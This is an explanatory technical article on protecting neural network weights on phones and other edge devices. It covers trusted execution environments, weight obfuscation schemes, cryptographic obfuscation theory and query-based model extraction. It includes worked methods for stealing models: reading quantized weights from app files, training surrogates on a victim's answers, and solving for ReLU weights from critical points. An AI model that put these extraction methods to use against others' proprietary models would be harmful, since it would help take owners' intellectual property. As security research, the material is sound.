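# Model Obfuscation on Edge Devices: Security Against Black-Box Stealing and Protection of the Weights

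## What the owner of a device can see of the model that runs on it

Model obfuscation is a group of techniques for keeping the owner of a device, such as a phone or the computer in a car, from copying a proprietary neural network that runs on it. They disguise the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A fast chip that the owner can inspect does most of the arithmetic with the disguised weights, and a small protected area of the processor then corrects the results.

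### Weights and public base models

A neural network consists of layers, and most of the computation in a layer is multiplying an input by a matrix of weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. The weights then stay fixed, and running the trained network on new data is called inference.

Ordinary software reaches a device as compiled machine instructions, but a model usually arrives as a file that lists its layers and weights, as Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine explain in *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025). A separate program called an inference engine reads the file and carries out the model's operations. Only a few engines are widely used and most are open source, so a person who has the file can generally run the model.

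Many companies build their model by taking an openly available one, the public base model, and training it further on their own private data, which is called fine-tuning. The result is the victim model, the proprietary model that an attacker wants to copy. The attacker's copy is called the surrogate model. The attacker can also download the public base model, which already resembles the victim and lacks only the changes from fine-tuning.

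Companies put models on devices for several reasons. Google names privacy, offline use and lower inference cost. Rules in healthcare and finance typically limit the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, 2026). Cars and robots have to react immediately and cannot depend on a remote server (Saini, Jiang and Liu, *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, 2026).

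By default, the Chrome browser downloads Google's Gemini Nano to desktop computers as a multi-gigabyte file named weights.bin, according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). For some functions, such as proofreading, Chrome also downloads extra weights that specialise the base model, according to Google's *Model management in Chrome*.

### The cloud customer and the device owner

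A customer of a cloud service sends an input and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. An attacker in this position, who can only query the model and see its answers, is called a black-box attacker. The answer may give a probability for every class or only the predicted class (a label-only output).

The owner of a device is in a much stronger position than a black-box attacker. To produce an answer, the downloaded model passes through the device's storage, its working memory and usually an accelerator, all of which the owner can inspect. The accelerator is a graphics processor or a neural processor (NPU) built for matrix arithmetic. An attacker who can read the weights and the intermediate values of the computation is called a white-box attacker. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI on mobile phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues judge such attacks practical when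 attackers run the app on their own instrumented phone, and harder when the target is another person's device.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues, in *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), checked 24 popular Android apps covering eight AI tasks and found that every one returned only a label. The apps still computed the probabilities as an intermediate step, and a white-box attacker can read them from memory unless they are protected. Returning only a label therefore limits what the device owner can see only if the earlier steps are also hidden.

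The simplest theft can take little effort, as it did with SafetyCore, a Google service for Android that detects nudity in pictures so that the Google Messages app can blur them. The service runs its model on the phone for privacy. Guyomard and his co-authors, who work for Skyld, a company that sells model protection, searched the service's files on a Pixel 6 and recognised the model by a four-letter format identifier near the start of one of them. The weights had been compressed to 8-bit integers to save memory. This did not protect them, because the file also held the scale *s* and the zero point *z* used in the compression, and the formula *w* ≈ *s*(*w*<sub>q</sub> − *z*) turns each stored integer *w*<sub>q</sub> back into a close approximation of the original weight *w*.

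### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Encrypting the model file is an obvious remedy and adds little delay. Nayan, Guo and colleagues, in another *SoK* (2024), a survey of on-device model extraction from the USENIX Security conference, measured 0.02 seconds to decrypt a one-megabyte model on a Pixel 6. Encryption stops anyone who merely unpacks the app. But the device cannot run the model on conventionally encrypted weights, so the app has to decrypt them first, which leaves them readable in memory. An owner with administrator rights can attach an instrumentation tool to the function that loads the model and copy the weights. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted data, but Saini and colleagues consider it often too slow for language models that must answer quickly.

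Surveys of deployed apps have found both readable models and encrypted models that could still be extracted. *Mind Your Weight(s)*, published in 2021, covered 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese markets. Of the 1,468 that contained machine learning, 41% did not protect their models, and fairly simple run-time analysis extracted models from 66% of the apps that protected theirs.

Nayan and colleagues repeated the exercise on about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were distinct, since many apps ship the same model. They could read 48.81% of all the models and 33.83% of the distinct ones straight from the packages. They also tried to extract ten encrypted models from memory with an existing tool, but did not obtain a complete copy of any of them. Some apps blocked instrumentation, and others required a local bank account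 or a foreign phone number before starting the model.

In a newer count, *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) crawled 63,121 apps from Google Play and found 403 with models in the common TensorFlow Lite format. These apps held 1,345 readable models and 21 encrypted ones. Its improved tool extracted 19 of the 21, against 7 for the older method. The true share of encrypted models is probably higher, because the search picked out apps partly by the usual file names, and a developer who encrypts a model may also rename it. The sample of encrypted models is small, but the extraction results suggest that the earlier failure with ten models had more to do with the tool and the obstacles around each app than with the strength of the encryption. Extraction can take hours of work on one app, which deters mass copying but not a competitor who wants a particular model.

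### The trusted execution environment

Keeping the weights from the owner requires a place on the device that the owner cannot inspect. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to provide one by keeping code and data in an area of the processor that even someone who controls the operating system cannot reach. On most phones, the TEE uses Arm's TrustZone, which gives the processor a secure and a non-secure state. A memory controller blocks non-secure software from certain regions of memory. The Android Open Source Project's *Trusty TEE* page describes one implementation, a small secure operating system that runs alongside Android on the same processor.

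The simplest design would run the whole model inside TrustZone, but memory is one obstacle. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama-3-8B, an open language model with eight billion weights, which takes up 8 gigabytes even at 8 bits per weight. Ordinary smartphones have at most 24 gigabytes of memory in total. TrustZone also needs its protected memory in a few unbroken blocks, so systems usually reserve it when the device starts, and other apps then cannot use the memory set aside for the model.

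Speed is the larger problem. Phones normally assign the NPU to the non-secure side, where apps for photography and text recognition need it, so the TEE has only the main processor. On that processor, Llama-3-8B took 164 seconds in Wang and colleagues' test to read a prompt of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) before it could begin to answer. The NPU was 12.5 times as fast at this step. For neural networks in general, Zhang and colleagues cite a slowdown of up to 50 times when a TEE shields the entire model.

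Some accelerators have their own TEE, but Liu, Ouyang and colleagues note in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) that mature support is largely limited to recent Nvidia server processors. On most customers' devices, the accelerator is therefore untrusted, meaning that it lies outside the TEE and the attacker can read its memory.

### Obfuscate, compute, recover

Weight obfuscation splits the work between the trusted execution environment (TEE) and the untrusted accelerator. The accelerator performs the matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation, using a disguised form of the proprietary weights. The TEE performs the lighter steps between them, such as normalisation, and holds the secret keys to the disguise.

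Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) write the procedure in a general form in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, where *W* is a weight matrix of the victim model and *X* is the input to the layer that contains it.

1. The TEE applies a secret transformation *O* and releases the obfuscated matrix *O*(*W*).
2. The accelerator multiplies and returns *X*·*O*(*W*).
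3. The TEE applies a recovery step *R*, which uses the secret keys, and obtains *R*(*X*·*O*(*W*)) = *XW*, the result that the unprotected layer would have given.

A small example uses two of the simplest transformations, scaling columns and changing their order. Take

*W* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *X* = (5, 6),

where each inner bracket is a row of the matrix. The correct result is *XW* = (5·1 + 6·3, 5·2 + 6·4) = (23, 34).

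The secret key tells the TEE to multiply the first column by 2 and the second by 10, and then to swap them. Scaling gives [[2, 20], [6, 40]], and the swap gives

*O*(*W*) = [[20, 2], [40, 6]].

The accelerator receives this matrix and computes *X*·*O*(*W*) = (5·20 + 6·40, 5·2 + 6·6) = (340, 46). The TEE swaps the two numbers back to (46, 340), then divides the first by 2 and the second by 10 to get (23, 34).

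The saving is slight with two columns, where the accelerator did four multiplications and the TEE two divisions, but it grows with the size of the matrix. For a single input row and a square matrix with *n* columns, the accelerator does *n*² multiplications and the TEE *n* divisions. At *n* = 4,096, that is about 16.8 million multiplications and 4,096 divisions.

The restored product *XW* has to stay inside the TEE, because an attacker who knew both *X* and *XW* for enough independent inputs could solve linear equations for *W*. In the example, two inputs would suffice. Some systems, including ShadowNet and TransLinkGuard, also hide the input. The TEE adds a mask *M* of secret random values and sends *X* + *M* to the accelerator, which returns (*X* + *M*)·*O*(*W*). The TEE then subtracts *M*·*O*(*W*) and recovers *XW* from the result.

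The TEE must be able to correct the result quickly, which limits the choice of *O*. Adding a dense matrix of independent random numbers to *W* would hide it well, but to correct the result the TEE would have to multiply *X* by that random matrix, which takes as much computation as *XW* itself. Zhou and colleagues call the construction self-defeating for this reason. A practical scheme needs a transformation regular enough for someone with the key to reverse quickly, but an attacker without the key can look for the same regularity.

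### The attacker that most papers assume

Most papers on weight obfuscation assume the same threat model, which Zhou and colleagues spell out. The attacker owns the device and is "honest but curious", meaning that the device follows the protocol and returns correct products while the attacker records everything outside the TEE: the inputs the TEE sends out, the obfuscated weights and the products. Many schemes change their keys from time to time. Each change produces another obfuscated version of the same weight matrix, called a view, and the attacker can keep every view.

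The attacker also has the public base model, identified with known fingerprinting methods, and a little task data, usually less than 1% of the amount used to train the victim model. The attacker labels this data by querying the victim. Zhang and colleagues further assume that the attacker can work out the network's architecture and that the TEE outputs only labels. The attack succeeds if it produces a surrogate model that does the task about as well as the victim, even if it doesn't recover every weight exactly.

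Some of these assumptions help the attacker and others help the defender. The public base model greatly helps the attacker, but a company that trains its model from scratch does not supply one. The limit on task data helps the defender, since a competitor in the same business might have far more. The assumption of correct behaviour also helps the defender, because a real owner can tamper with the traffic. Saini and colleagues drop this last assumption and let the attacker alter any message between the TEE and the accelerator, so the TEE must check the products it gets back as well as restore them.

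All of these papers assume that the TEE is secure. They exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Wang and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on memory, because TrustZone does not encrypt memory. An attacker who broke into the TEE could read the keys there and undo the obfuscation of every layer.

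## Two meanings of black-box security

Papers on weight obfuscation often promise to reduce a white-box attacker to a black-box one. That promise can mean two different things.

The relative claim is that the device's owner, who sees the disguised weights and everything else outside the TEE, can compute from them only what an attacker with query access alone could also compute. The absolute claim is that an attacker with only query access cannot copy the model.

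Defenders mostly aim at the relative claim. Zhang and colleagues take as their upper bound a model that runs entirely inside the TEE and returns only labels, and they do not try to limit what the labels reveal. By their account, this aim is worthwhile because a black-box attacker usually needs tens of thousands of queries and ends up with a less accurate copy, while an attacker who can read the weights needs a negligible number of queries. This argument concerns resistance to queries, meaning how hard it is to copy a model from its answers alone.

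For a given victim model, public material and query limit, let the black-box level *q* be the highest accuracy a surrogate can reach when the attacker has only the queries and the public material. Let *v* be the highest accuracy it can reach when the attacker also sees everything outside the TEE. This attacker can ignore the extra information, so *v* is never lower than *q*. For copying, the relative claim is that *v* is practically equal to *q*, and the absolute claim is that *q* is well below the victim's own accuracy.

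### Why obfuscation leaves the answers as revealing as before

Obfuscation works on the gap between *v* and *q*. It cannot lower *q*, and the argument for this needs three premises:

1. The obfuscated model gives the same answer as the original model to every input.
2. The owner of the device can choose inputs and read the answers.
3. A query attack uses only those inputs and answers, together with material that the attacker has anyway.

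Suppose a query attack copies the original model, and the attacker runs the same attack against the obfuscated one. The first input is the same because it does not depend on any answer, and by the first premise the obfuscated model returns the same answer. The attack therefore chooses the same second input, receives the same second answer, and so on until it produces the same surrogate. If the attack makes random choices, it produces each possible surrogate with the same probability as before.

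The company can lower *q* only by giving up one of the first two premises. It can change the answers by rounding them or withholding the probabilities, or it can have the TEE refuse to answer after a certain number of queries. Either measure would work just as well for an unobfuscated model in the TEE. Obfuscation may also make the model answer more slowly, but this delays paying customers as much as the attacker.

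*Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) illustrates the limit with a credit card number. If a program prints the number whenever the input is 0, every faithful obfuscation will print it too, but a good obfuscator should hide a number that appears only in a source code comment.

### A linear scorer and a random table

Some models have no resistance to queries at all. A linear scorer takes *d* numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds a constant:

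*f*(*x*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>d</sub>*x*<sub>d</sub> + *b*.

A linear model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, the *d* weights and the bias *b*. If the model returns exact real-valued scores, an attacker can recover them all with *d* + 1 queries. The attacker first sends all zeros, which returns *b*. Sending a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere returns *w*<sub>1</sub> + *b*, and subtracting *b* gives *w*<sub>1</sub>. Repeating this for the other positions gives the remaining weights. With three inputs, for example, the answers 4, 6, 3 and 4.5 give *b* = 4 and the weights 2, −1 and 0.5. Fewer queries cannot determine the model completely, because *d* linear equations in *d* + 1 unknowns cannot have a unique solution.

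An attacker can therefore use 1,001 queries to copy a scorer with 1,000 inputs, even if the whole scorer is inside a perfect TEE. For that deployment, the relative claim is true but the absolute claim is false. A scorer that returned only "accept" or "refuse" would take more queries to copy, because each answer would reveal at most one bit, but that added protection would come from the company changing the answers.

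A random lookup table has the opposite properties. Suppose the table assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs by an independent coin toss. Each query reveals one entry and nothing about the others. After 10,000 queries, the attacker knows just under 1% of the table and has to guess the rest, so the copy is right on about 50.5% of inputs, compared with 50% for pure guessing. A copy that is right on 95% of inputs takes about 944,000 queries, and recovering the whole table requires querying every input.

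The absolute claim holds for this table as fully as it can for anything of its size. But the relative claim fails, because the table is only 128 kilobytes and an owner who finds it in a readable file can copy it at once. Putting the table inside the TEE would make both claims true. Neither claim implies the other, and a company that wants to prevent copying needs both.

Useful neural networks lie between the scorer and the table. They work on new inputs because their answers follow patterns, and an attacker can learn some of those patterns from a sample of answers. The sample size needed for a real network has to be found by experiment.

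### Virtual black-box obfuscation

The relative claim has an exact ancestor in cryptography. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, defined what they called virtual black-box obfuscation. They gave one definition for general programs and one for circuits, which are networks of logic gates with an input of fixed length. An obfuscator *O* turns a circuit *C* into another circuit *O*(*C*) and has to meet three conditions:

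- *O*(*C*) computes the same function as *C*.
- *O*(*C*) is at most polynomially larger than *C*, so its size may grow as, say, the square or cube of the original size but not exponentially.
- For every efficient attacker *A* there is an efficient program *S*, the simulator, such that for every circuit *C*

|Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*<sup>*C*</sup> = 1]| ≤ *ε*(|*C*|).

Here "efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially. The attacker *A* receives the full text of the obfuscated circuit and outputs a single bit, the answer to some yes-or-no question about *C*. The simulator *S* receives only the circuit's size |*C*| and can send inputs to *C* and read the outputs, as the superscript indicates. The probabilities that *A* and *S* output 1 may differ by at most *ε*, which must shrink faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in |*C*|. If such a simulator exists for every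 attacker, then the text of the obfuscated circuit gives no advantage over queries in answering yes-or-no questions about *C*.

Barak and his co-authors limited the attacker's output to one bit because an attacker who may output anything can output *O*(*C*), which is a working copy of the program. A simulator cannot produce a working copy if the function is hard to learn from queries, so no obfuscator could meet a definition that covered every possible output for such functions. Because *O*(*C*) is a working copy, software obfuscation of this kind would also not stop a competitor from taking the scrambled model and running it as it is, although the competitor could not read it.

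The definition is also permissive because the simulator may make any polynomial number of queries. Barak and colleagues point out that a function is trivially obfuscatable if queries can determine it exactly and efficiently, because the obfuscator can run the query attack itself and publish the result. A file that shows all the linear scorer's weights therefore satisfies the definition, since the simulator can find the same weights with *d* + 1 queries. In practice, whether copying a commercial model is profitable may depend on whether it takes no queries or a million. A practical version of the relative claim therefore has to fix the number of queries, as the definition of *q* above does.

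### Why no general method exists

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet their definition for all programs. The proof exploits a difference between having a program and being able to query it. A person who has the program, however scrambled, can give its text to another program as an input. Lecture slides from UIC, the University of Illinois Chicago, contain a compact version with a single program:

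1. Choose three secret random strings *α*, *β* and *γ*, each *k* bits long.
2. Write a program *P* that handles an input *x* as follows. If *x* equals *α*, *P* outputs *β*. If *x* is the text of a program that outputs *β* when it runs on *α*, then *P* outputs *γ*. For any other input, *P* outputs nothing useful. To make sure that *P* always finishes, it stops the test run after a fixed number of steps.
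3. Give an attacker the obfuscated program *O*(*P*). The attacker feeds the text of *O*(*P*) into *O*(*P*) itself. Since *O*(*P*) computes the same function as *P*, it outputs *β* on *α*, so it passes the test and the attacker receives *γ*. The attacker did not have to understand a line of the code.
4. Now give someone only query access to *P*. To get a useful answer, this person must either guess *α* or submit a program that outputs *β* on *α*, which amounts to guessing *β*. If *k* is 128, even 10<sup>18</sup> queries give a chance of success below one in 10<sup>20</sup>.
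5. Let the attacker's one-bit output be the first bit of *γ*. The attacker who has the code always gets it right. A simulator with query access can do practically no better than toss a coin, so no simulator matches this attacker.

These steps work for any obfuscator that preserves what *P* computes, whatever its scrambling method and even if it has unlimited computing time.

Circuits need an extra idea because an obfuscated circuit may be too long to fit into its own input. This case matters for neural networks, which are closer to circuits than to general programs because they usually have a maximum input size. Barak and his co-authors solved the problem by building into the circuit a helper that holds an encryption key. The helper outputs the encrypted bits of *α*, performs single logic operations on encrypted bits and returns encrypted results. It also reveals *α* if given a list of encrypted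 bits that decrypts to *β*. An attacker who has the obfuscated circuit can follow it gate by gate, using the helper for each operation, until they have an encrypted *β* that they can submit to obtain *α*. Someone with only query access cannot do this because they have no circuit to follow.

This version needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Almost all of cryptography assumes that they exist. For efficient obfuscators, the proof does not need to assume this separately, because an efficient obfuscator could be used to construct a one-way function.

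### What the result means for neural networks

The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works for every program, and two natural ways around it fail. The first is to allow occasional mistakes, which seems reasonable for neural networks. Barak and colleagues showed that the theorem still holds when the obfuscated program may give a wrong answer on any given input with a very small probability.

The other is to obfuscate only simple programs, but the result also holds for constant-depth threshold circuits, under widely believed assumptions such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, so it is a simple artificial neuron. A neural network with few layers can imitate a circuit of these gates, so a method that worked for every shallow network would contradict the theorem.

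But the theorem does not show that a particular image classifier or language model is impossible to obfuscate. The paper describes its counterexample as somewhat contrived, and a program containing secret strings and a mechanism that reacts to its own code would be unusual in a product. The paper leaves open whether obfuscation is possible for a restricted class that still contains useful programs. A company therefore cannot cite the theorem as proof that its classifier is exposed. A vendor also cannot promise virtual black-box security by claiming that its software method works for any network.

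Like the random table, the counterexample satisfies the absolute claim but not the relative one. Queries reveal practically nothing about the circuits that Barak and his co-authors constructed, but anyone who obtains any working version of them can efficiently reconstruct the original source code.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The 2001 paper also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which the impossibility proof does not rule out. This goal requires that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient attacker can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Virtual black-box security would imply this property, because a simulator that can only query the two programs gets identical answers from both.

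For a neural network, the weaker guarantee would hide some facts about the weights. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weight file but not the network's answers. An indistinguishability obfuscator would hide which order the company used. Showing that it hides a particular secret requires an equivalent program that doesn't contain the secret. Barak discusses a program that contains a decryption key and decrypts only certain emails. It is not obvious that an equivalent program without the key exists, and an owner who had one would not need the obfuscator. The same difficulty arises if every network of a given size that gives the same answers as the victim has essentially the same weights.

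The first candidate construction appeared in 2013, and cryptographers have since used the idea to build many other tools. It requires too much computation and storage to be practical for neural networks. In an early implementation that Barak cites, obfuscating a circuit of just 16 OR gates produced 31 gigabytes of data. A more recent podcast summary, Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, reports over six hours and 50 gigabytes for a 4-bit circuit. If the 4 bits are the input, the circuit has only 16 possible inputs, and a table of its outputs would fit on one line. A neural network that takes a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has about 1.2 million input bits.

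Researchers are reducing some of this computation. Many constructions start from functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder learn the result of one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else. Turning this into an obfuscator normally means running the encryption again for each input bit. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replaced that repetition with simple matrix products and estimated that this step becomes at least 2<sup>118</sup> times faster. Decryption in the underlying scheme still takes the most computation, and in their June 2026 revision they still write that indistinguishability obfuscation "remains far from practical".

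The working code has covered less than the theory. The implementation described in Suegami (2025), *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, encrypted only a single built-in key, not the entire circuit, and according to the slides, its security settings may have been too optimistic. The project's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, scheduled a first complete obfuscation with at least 64 input bits, enough for eight ordinary characters of text, for the third quarter of 2026.

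### What a TEE changes

The impossibility proof assumes that the attacker holds a complete program. In step 3, the attacker supplies the whole text of *O*(*P*) as an input. This step fails if part of the program exists only inside protected hardware, because the attacker then has no complete text to supply.

Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues (2017) used this to build HOP, a system that obfuscates general programs with the help of secure hardware. They proved that it meets a simulator-based definition of security and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first implementation of a provably secure virtual black-box scheme. The proof assumes that secrets stored in the hardware stay hidden, and papers on weight obfuscation make the same assumption about the TEE.

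Running the entire model inside a TEE and releasing only its answers is a simple way to make the relative claim true. The device's owner then sees only what a black-box attacker sees, so the simulator has nothing extra to generate. Weight obfuscation is faster, but it also exposes the disguised weights, the inputs to each layer and the products to the owner, so the relative claim needs a new argument for each scheme.

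Under the simulator definition, such an argument would have to show that a simulator using only queries and public material can produce disguised matrices, layer inputs and products that no efficient attacker could tell from the real ones. This is a stronger requirement than simulating one bit, but it is at least conceivable here because the disguised weights do not form a working model without the TEE. If a simulator could do this with few queries, an attacker could run it instead of inspecting the device, so *v* would be practically equal to *q*.

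The two-column example from the previous section fails this test. The TEE scaled and swapped the columns of [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and released [[20, 2], [40, 6]]. In the original, the lower entry is 3 times the upper one in the first column and 2 times in the second. The released matrix has the same ratios in the opposite order. If this matrix belonged to a layer deep inside a network that returned only labels, a simulator would have to work out those ratios from the labels, and there is no general reason to expect it could. The obfuscation is perfectly correct and hides the individual numbers, but it still gives the owner information that queries may not give.

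The relative claim can therefore be true of a scheme that uses a TEE, but the TEE doesn't guarantee it. The TEE doesn't help establish the absolute claim as long as the model answers every query faithfully.

### The extraction game

Researchers who study weight obfuscation often test schemes against particular attacks and do not construct simulators. Zhou and colleagues formally define the goal of these tests using a game between a company and an attacker.

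The game starts from the threat model in the previous section. The attacker also gets a full public description of the obfuscation scheme and lacks only the secrets. Two budgets limit what else the attacker can collect:

- The view budget *T* is the number of views that the attacker may record. In the game, each view covers every layer computed outside the TEE and includes the released input and the product as well as the obfuscated weights.
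- The data budget *B* is the number of labelled examples that the attacker may use.

The attacker can also see the model's normal outputs and can choose later queries in the light of earlier observations. Any method is allowed if it runs in polynomial time. At the end, the attacker submits a surrogate, and both models take the same test. The attacker wins if

accuracy of the surrogate ≥ accuracy of the victim − *δ*.

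For classification tasks, Zhou and his co-authors set *δ* at 0.05, or five percentage points. If the victim model is 90% accurate, the attack succeeds if the surrogate reaches 85%.

The game concerns one kind of harm, a surrogate that performs well on the company's task, while the simulator definition covers every yes-or-no question about the program. A scheme might resist extraction in the game and still reveal, for example, which layers the company changed most during fine-tuning. For a company that worries only about a competing product, the game is closer to the problem it faces, and the game's budgets are concrete numbers that experimenters can use.

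The simulator definition compares an attacker who has the obfuscated program with someone who can only query it. The game compares the surrogate with the victim, so its result depends on both the relative and the absolute claim. Suppose the victim's accuracy is 90% and queries alone produce a surrogate with 87%. The attacker wins even against a model that sits entirely inside a TEE, where the relative claim holds perfectly. If queries alone produce 60% and the exposed weights raise this to 80%, the attacker loses, even though the obfuscation left enough information exposed to add 20 percentage points to the surrogate's accuracy.

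A scheme resists the game if *v* is more than five points below the victim's accuracy. Since *q* is never higher than *v*, the absolute claim then holds by the same margin within the budgets. The relative claim does not follow, because *v* may still be far above *q*, so an experiment also has to measure the black-box level. Zhou and colleagues did so by fine-tuning the public base model on the attacker's small set of task data. In every combination of model and task they tested, this surrogate's test accuracy was more than 17 points below that of the surrogate built from the unprotected weights. Queries alone were therefore far from enough to win, and a win in those tests pointed to a leak from the weights.

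The measured black-box level comes from one attack without the weights, so it is still not *q* itself, and a better query attack might reach a higher accuracy. Zhou and colleagues call it an empirical reference point, not a formal bound. Similarly, the game's definition covers every polynomial-time attacker, but an experiment can run only the attacks that someone has thought of. One winning attack shows that the scheme is insecure for those budgets, but if an attack fails, a different one may still win.

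They do use a simulator in their paper, but only to show that placing one disguise on top of another does not make a model easier to extract. This holds if an efficient program can turn what the attacker sees under either disguise alone into what the attacker would see under both. The argument compares obfuscated deployments with each other, not with query access, so it does not establish the relative claim, even for a combination of many disguises.

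## What can be copied through queries alone

Query attacks, which set the black-box level, fall into two families. In one, the attacker trains a surrogate model on the victim's answers until it does the same job about as well. In the other, the attacker treats the answers as equations and solves them for the victim's weights.

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, distinguish task accuracy extraction from functionally equivalent extraction. Task accuracy extraction produces a surrogate that performs well on the victim model's task but may make different mistakes. Functionally equivalent extraction produces one that returns the victim's output for every input, including those the victim gets wrong. The extraction game requires only task accuracy.

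### Training a surrogate on the answers

The attack has four steps:

1. Collect inputs of roughly the right kind, such as photographs for an image classifier. They need no labels.
2. Send each input to the victim and record the answer.
3. Train a surrogate on these pairs, usually starting from a public base model so that fewer pairs are enough.
4. Test the surrogate. If it is not accurate enough, send more queries, for example inputs on which it is least certain.

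Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the surrogate's answers are from the victim's. If the victim gives class *k* the probability *p*<sub>k</sub> and the surrogate gives it *s*<sub>k</sub>, the usual loss for one input is

−Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> log *s*<sub>k</sub>,

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. With label-only output, the loss becomes −log *s*<sub>y</sub>, where *y* is the class that the victim named.

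Suppose the victim model rates a picture 60% cat, 30% lynx and 10% dog. The attacker can learn from these probabilities that the animal looks rather like a lynx, but not from the label "cat" alone. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a label from *K* classes carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits. For ten classes, that is about 3.3 bits. This limit applies to a single answer, but it does not set a minimum number of queries for a useful copy, because the attacker may start from a public base model.

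*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) was an early demonstration on image classifiers. The attacker did not know the victim model's architecture or training data and queried the model with random images from other collections. The surrogates still performed well, even when their architecture differed from the victim's. The researchers also made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30.

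### Distilling language models

Training one model on the outputs of another is also called distillation. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, and these cases show how much a model can learn from a known number of answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while R1, with 671 billion parameters, solved 79.8%. DeepSeek could see R1's full reasoning, which many commercial services hide from their customers.

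In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These counts don't measure how much the three companies' models gained from the exchanges, since each company also trained on other data.

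A language model's answer is far more useful for training a surrogate than a class label is, because the surrogate can learn to predict every token of the answer. If the average answer had 500 tokens, 16 million exchanges would supply 8 billion training targets. When the model runs on a device, the device's owner can collect answers without fraudulent accounts, and can query the model as fast as the hardware allows unless the company builds in a limit.

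### Why a ReLU network is piecewise linear

The second family of attacks relies on a property of networks that use the ReLU function, max(0, *v*). A neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, *v* = *w*·*x* + *c*. If *v* is positive, the neuron is active and outputs *v*; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0.

While no neuron switches between the two states, each one either passes on its sum unchanged or contributes nothing. The whole network then consists only of multiplications by fixed numbers and additions, so it simplifies to

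*f*(*x*) = *Γx* + *γ*

for some matrix *Γ* and vector *γ*. The space of possible inputs is divided into regions, each with its own *Γ* and *γ*. The output does not jump at the border between two regions, but its slope does.

At a point on such a border, called a critical point, one neuron's sum is zero, so the point satisfies *w*·*x* + *c* = 0. An attacker who finds enough critical points of the same neuron can solve for its weights.

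### A network with one hidden neuron

Consider a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron:

*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) = 3·max(0, 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> − 4) + 1.

The attacker knows that the network has this form, but not the numbers in it, and sees the exact output.

1. The attacker keeps *x*<sub>2</sub> at 0 and varies *x*<sub>1</sub>. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0) both return 1, so the output is flat there. The inputs (4, 0) and (5, 0) return 13 and 19, so the slope there is 6.
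2. A single neuron can cause only one change of slope, which must be where the two straight lines meet. Solving 1 = 13 + 6(*x*<sub>1</sub> − 4) gives *x*<sub>1</sub> = 2, so (2, 0) is a critical point.
3. The input (4, 1) returns 10, which is 3 less than (4, 0). The slope in the direction of *x*<sub>2</sub> is therefore −3.
4. The slopes (6, −3) are proportional to the neuron's weights. Since the neuron's sum is zero at (2, 0), the constant must satisfy 6·2 − 3·0 + *c* = 0, so *c* = −12.

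After five queries, the attacker has the surrogate

max(0, 6*x*<sub>1</sub> − 3*x*<sub>2</sub> − 12) + 1.

A copy can have different weights and still agree with the victim on every input, because 3·max(0, *v*) = max(0, 3*v*). An attacker cannot tell from the answers whether a neuron has weights (2, −1) and an output weight of 3, or weights (6, −3) and an output weight of 1. This is why researchers say that the attack recovers weights "up to scale". The attacker also cannot determine the order of the neurons within a layer from the answers.

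### More neurons and more layers

In a larger network, other neurons contribute to the slope on both sides of a critical point. The attacker can cancel their contribution with a second difference, which Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, write as

*f*(*x* + *δ*) + *f*(*x* − *δ*) − 2*f*(*x*),

where *x* is the critical point and *δ* a small step. Any part of the output that changes linearly cancels. What remains is *a*|*w*·*δ*|, where *a* is the neuron's effect on the output.

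At the point (2, 0) in the example, a step of (1, 0) gives 7 + 1 − 2 = 6 and a step of (0, 1) gives 1 + 4 − 2 = 3, so the sizes of the two weights are in the ratio 6 to 3. A step of (1, 1) also gives 3. It would give 9 if the weights had the same sign, so their signs are opposite.

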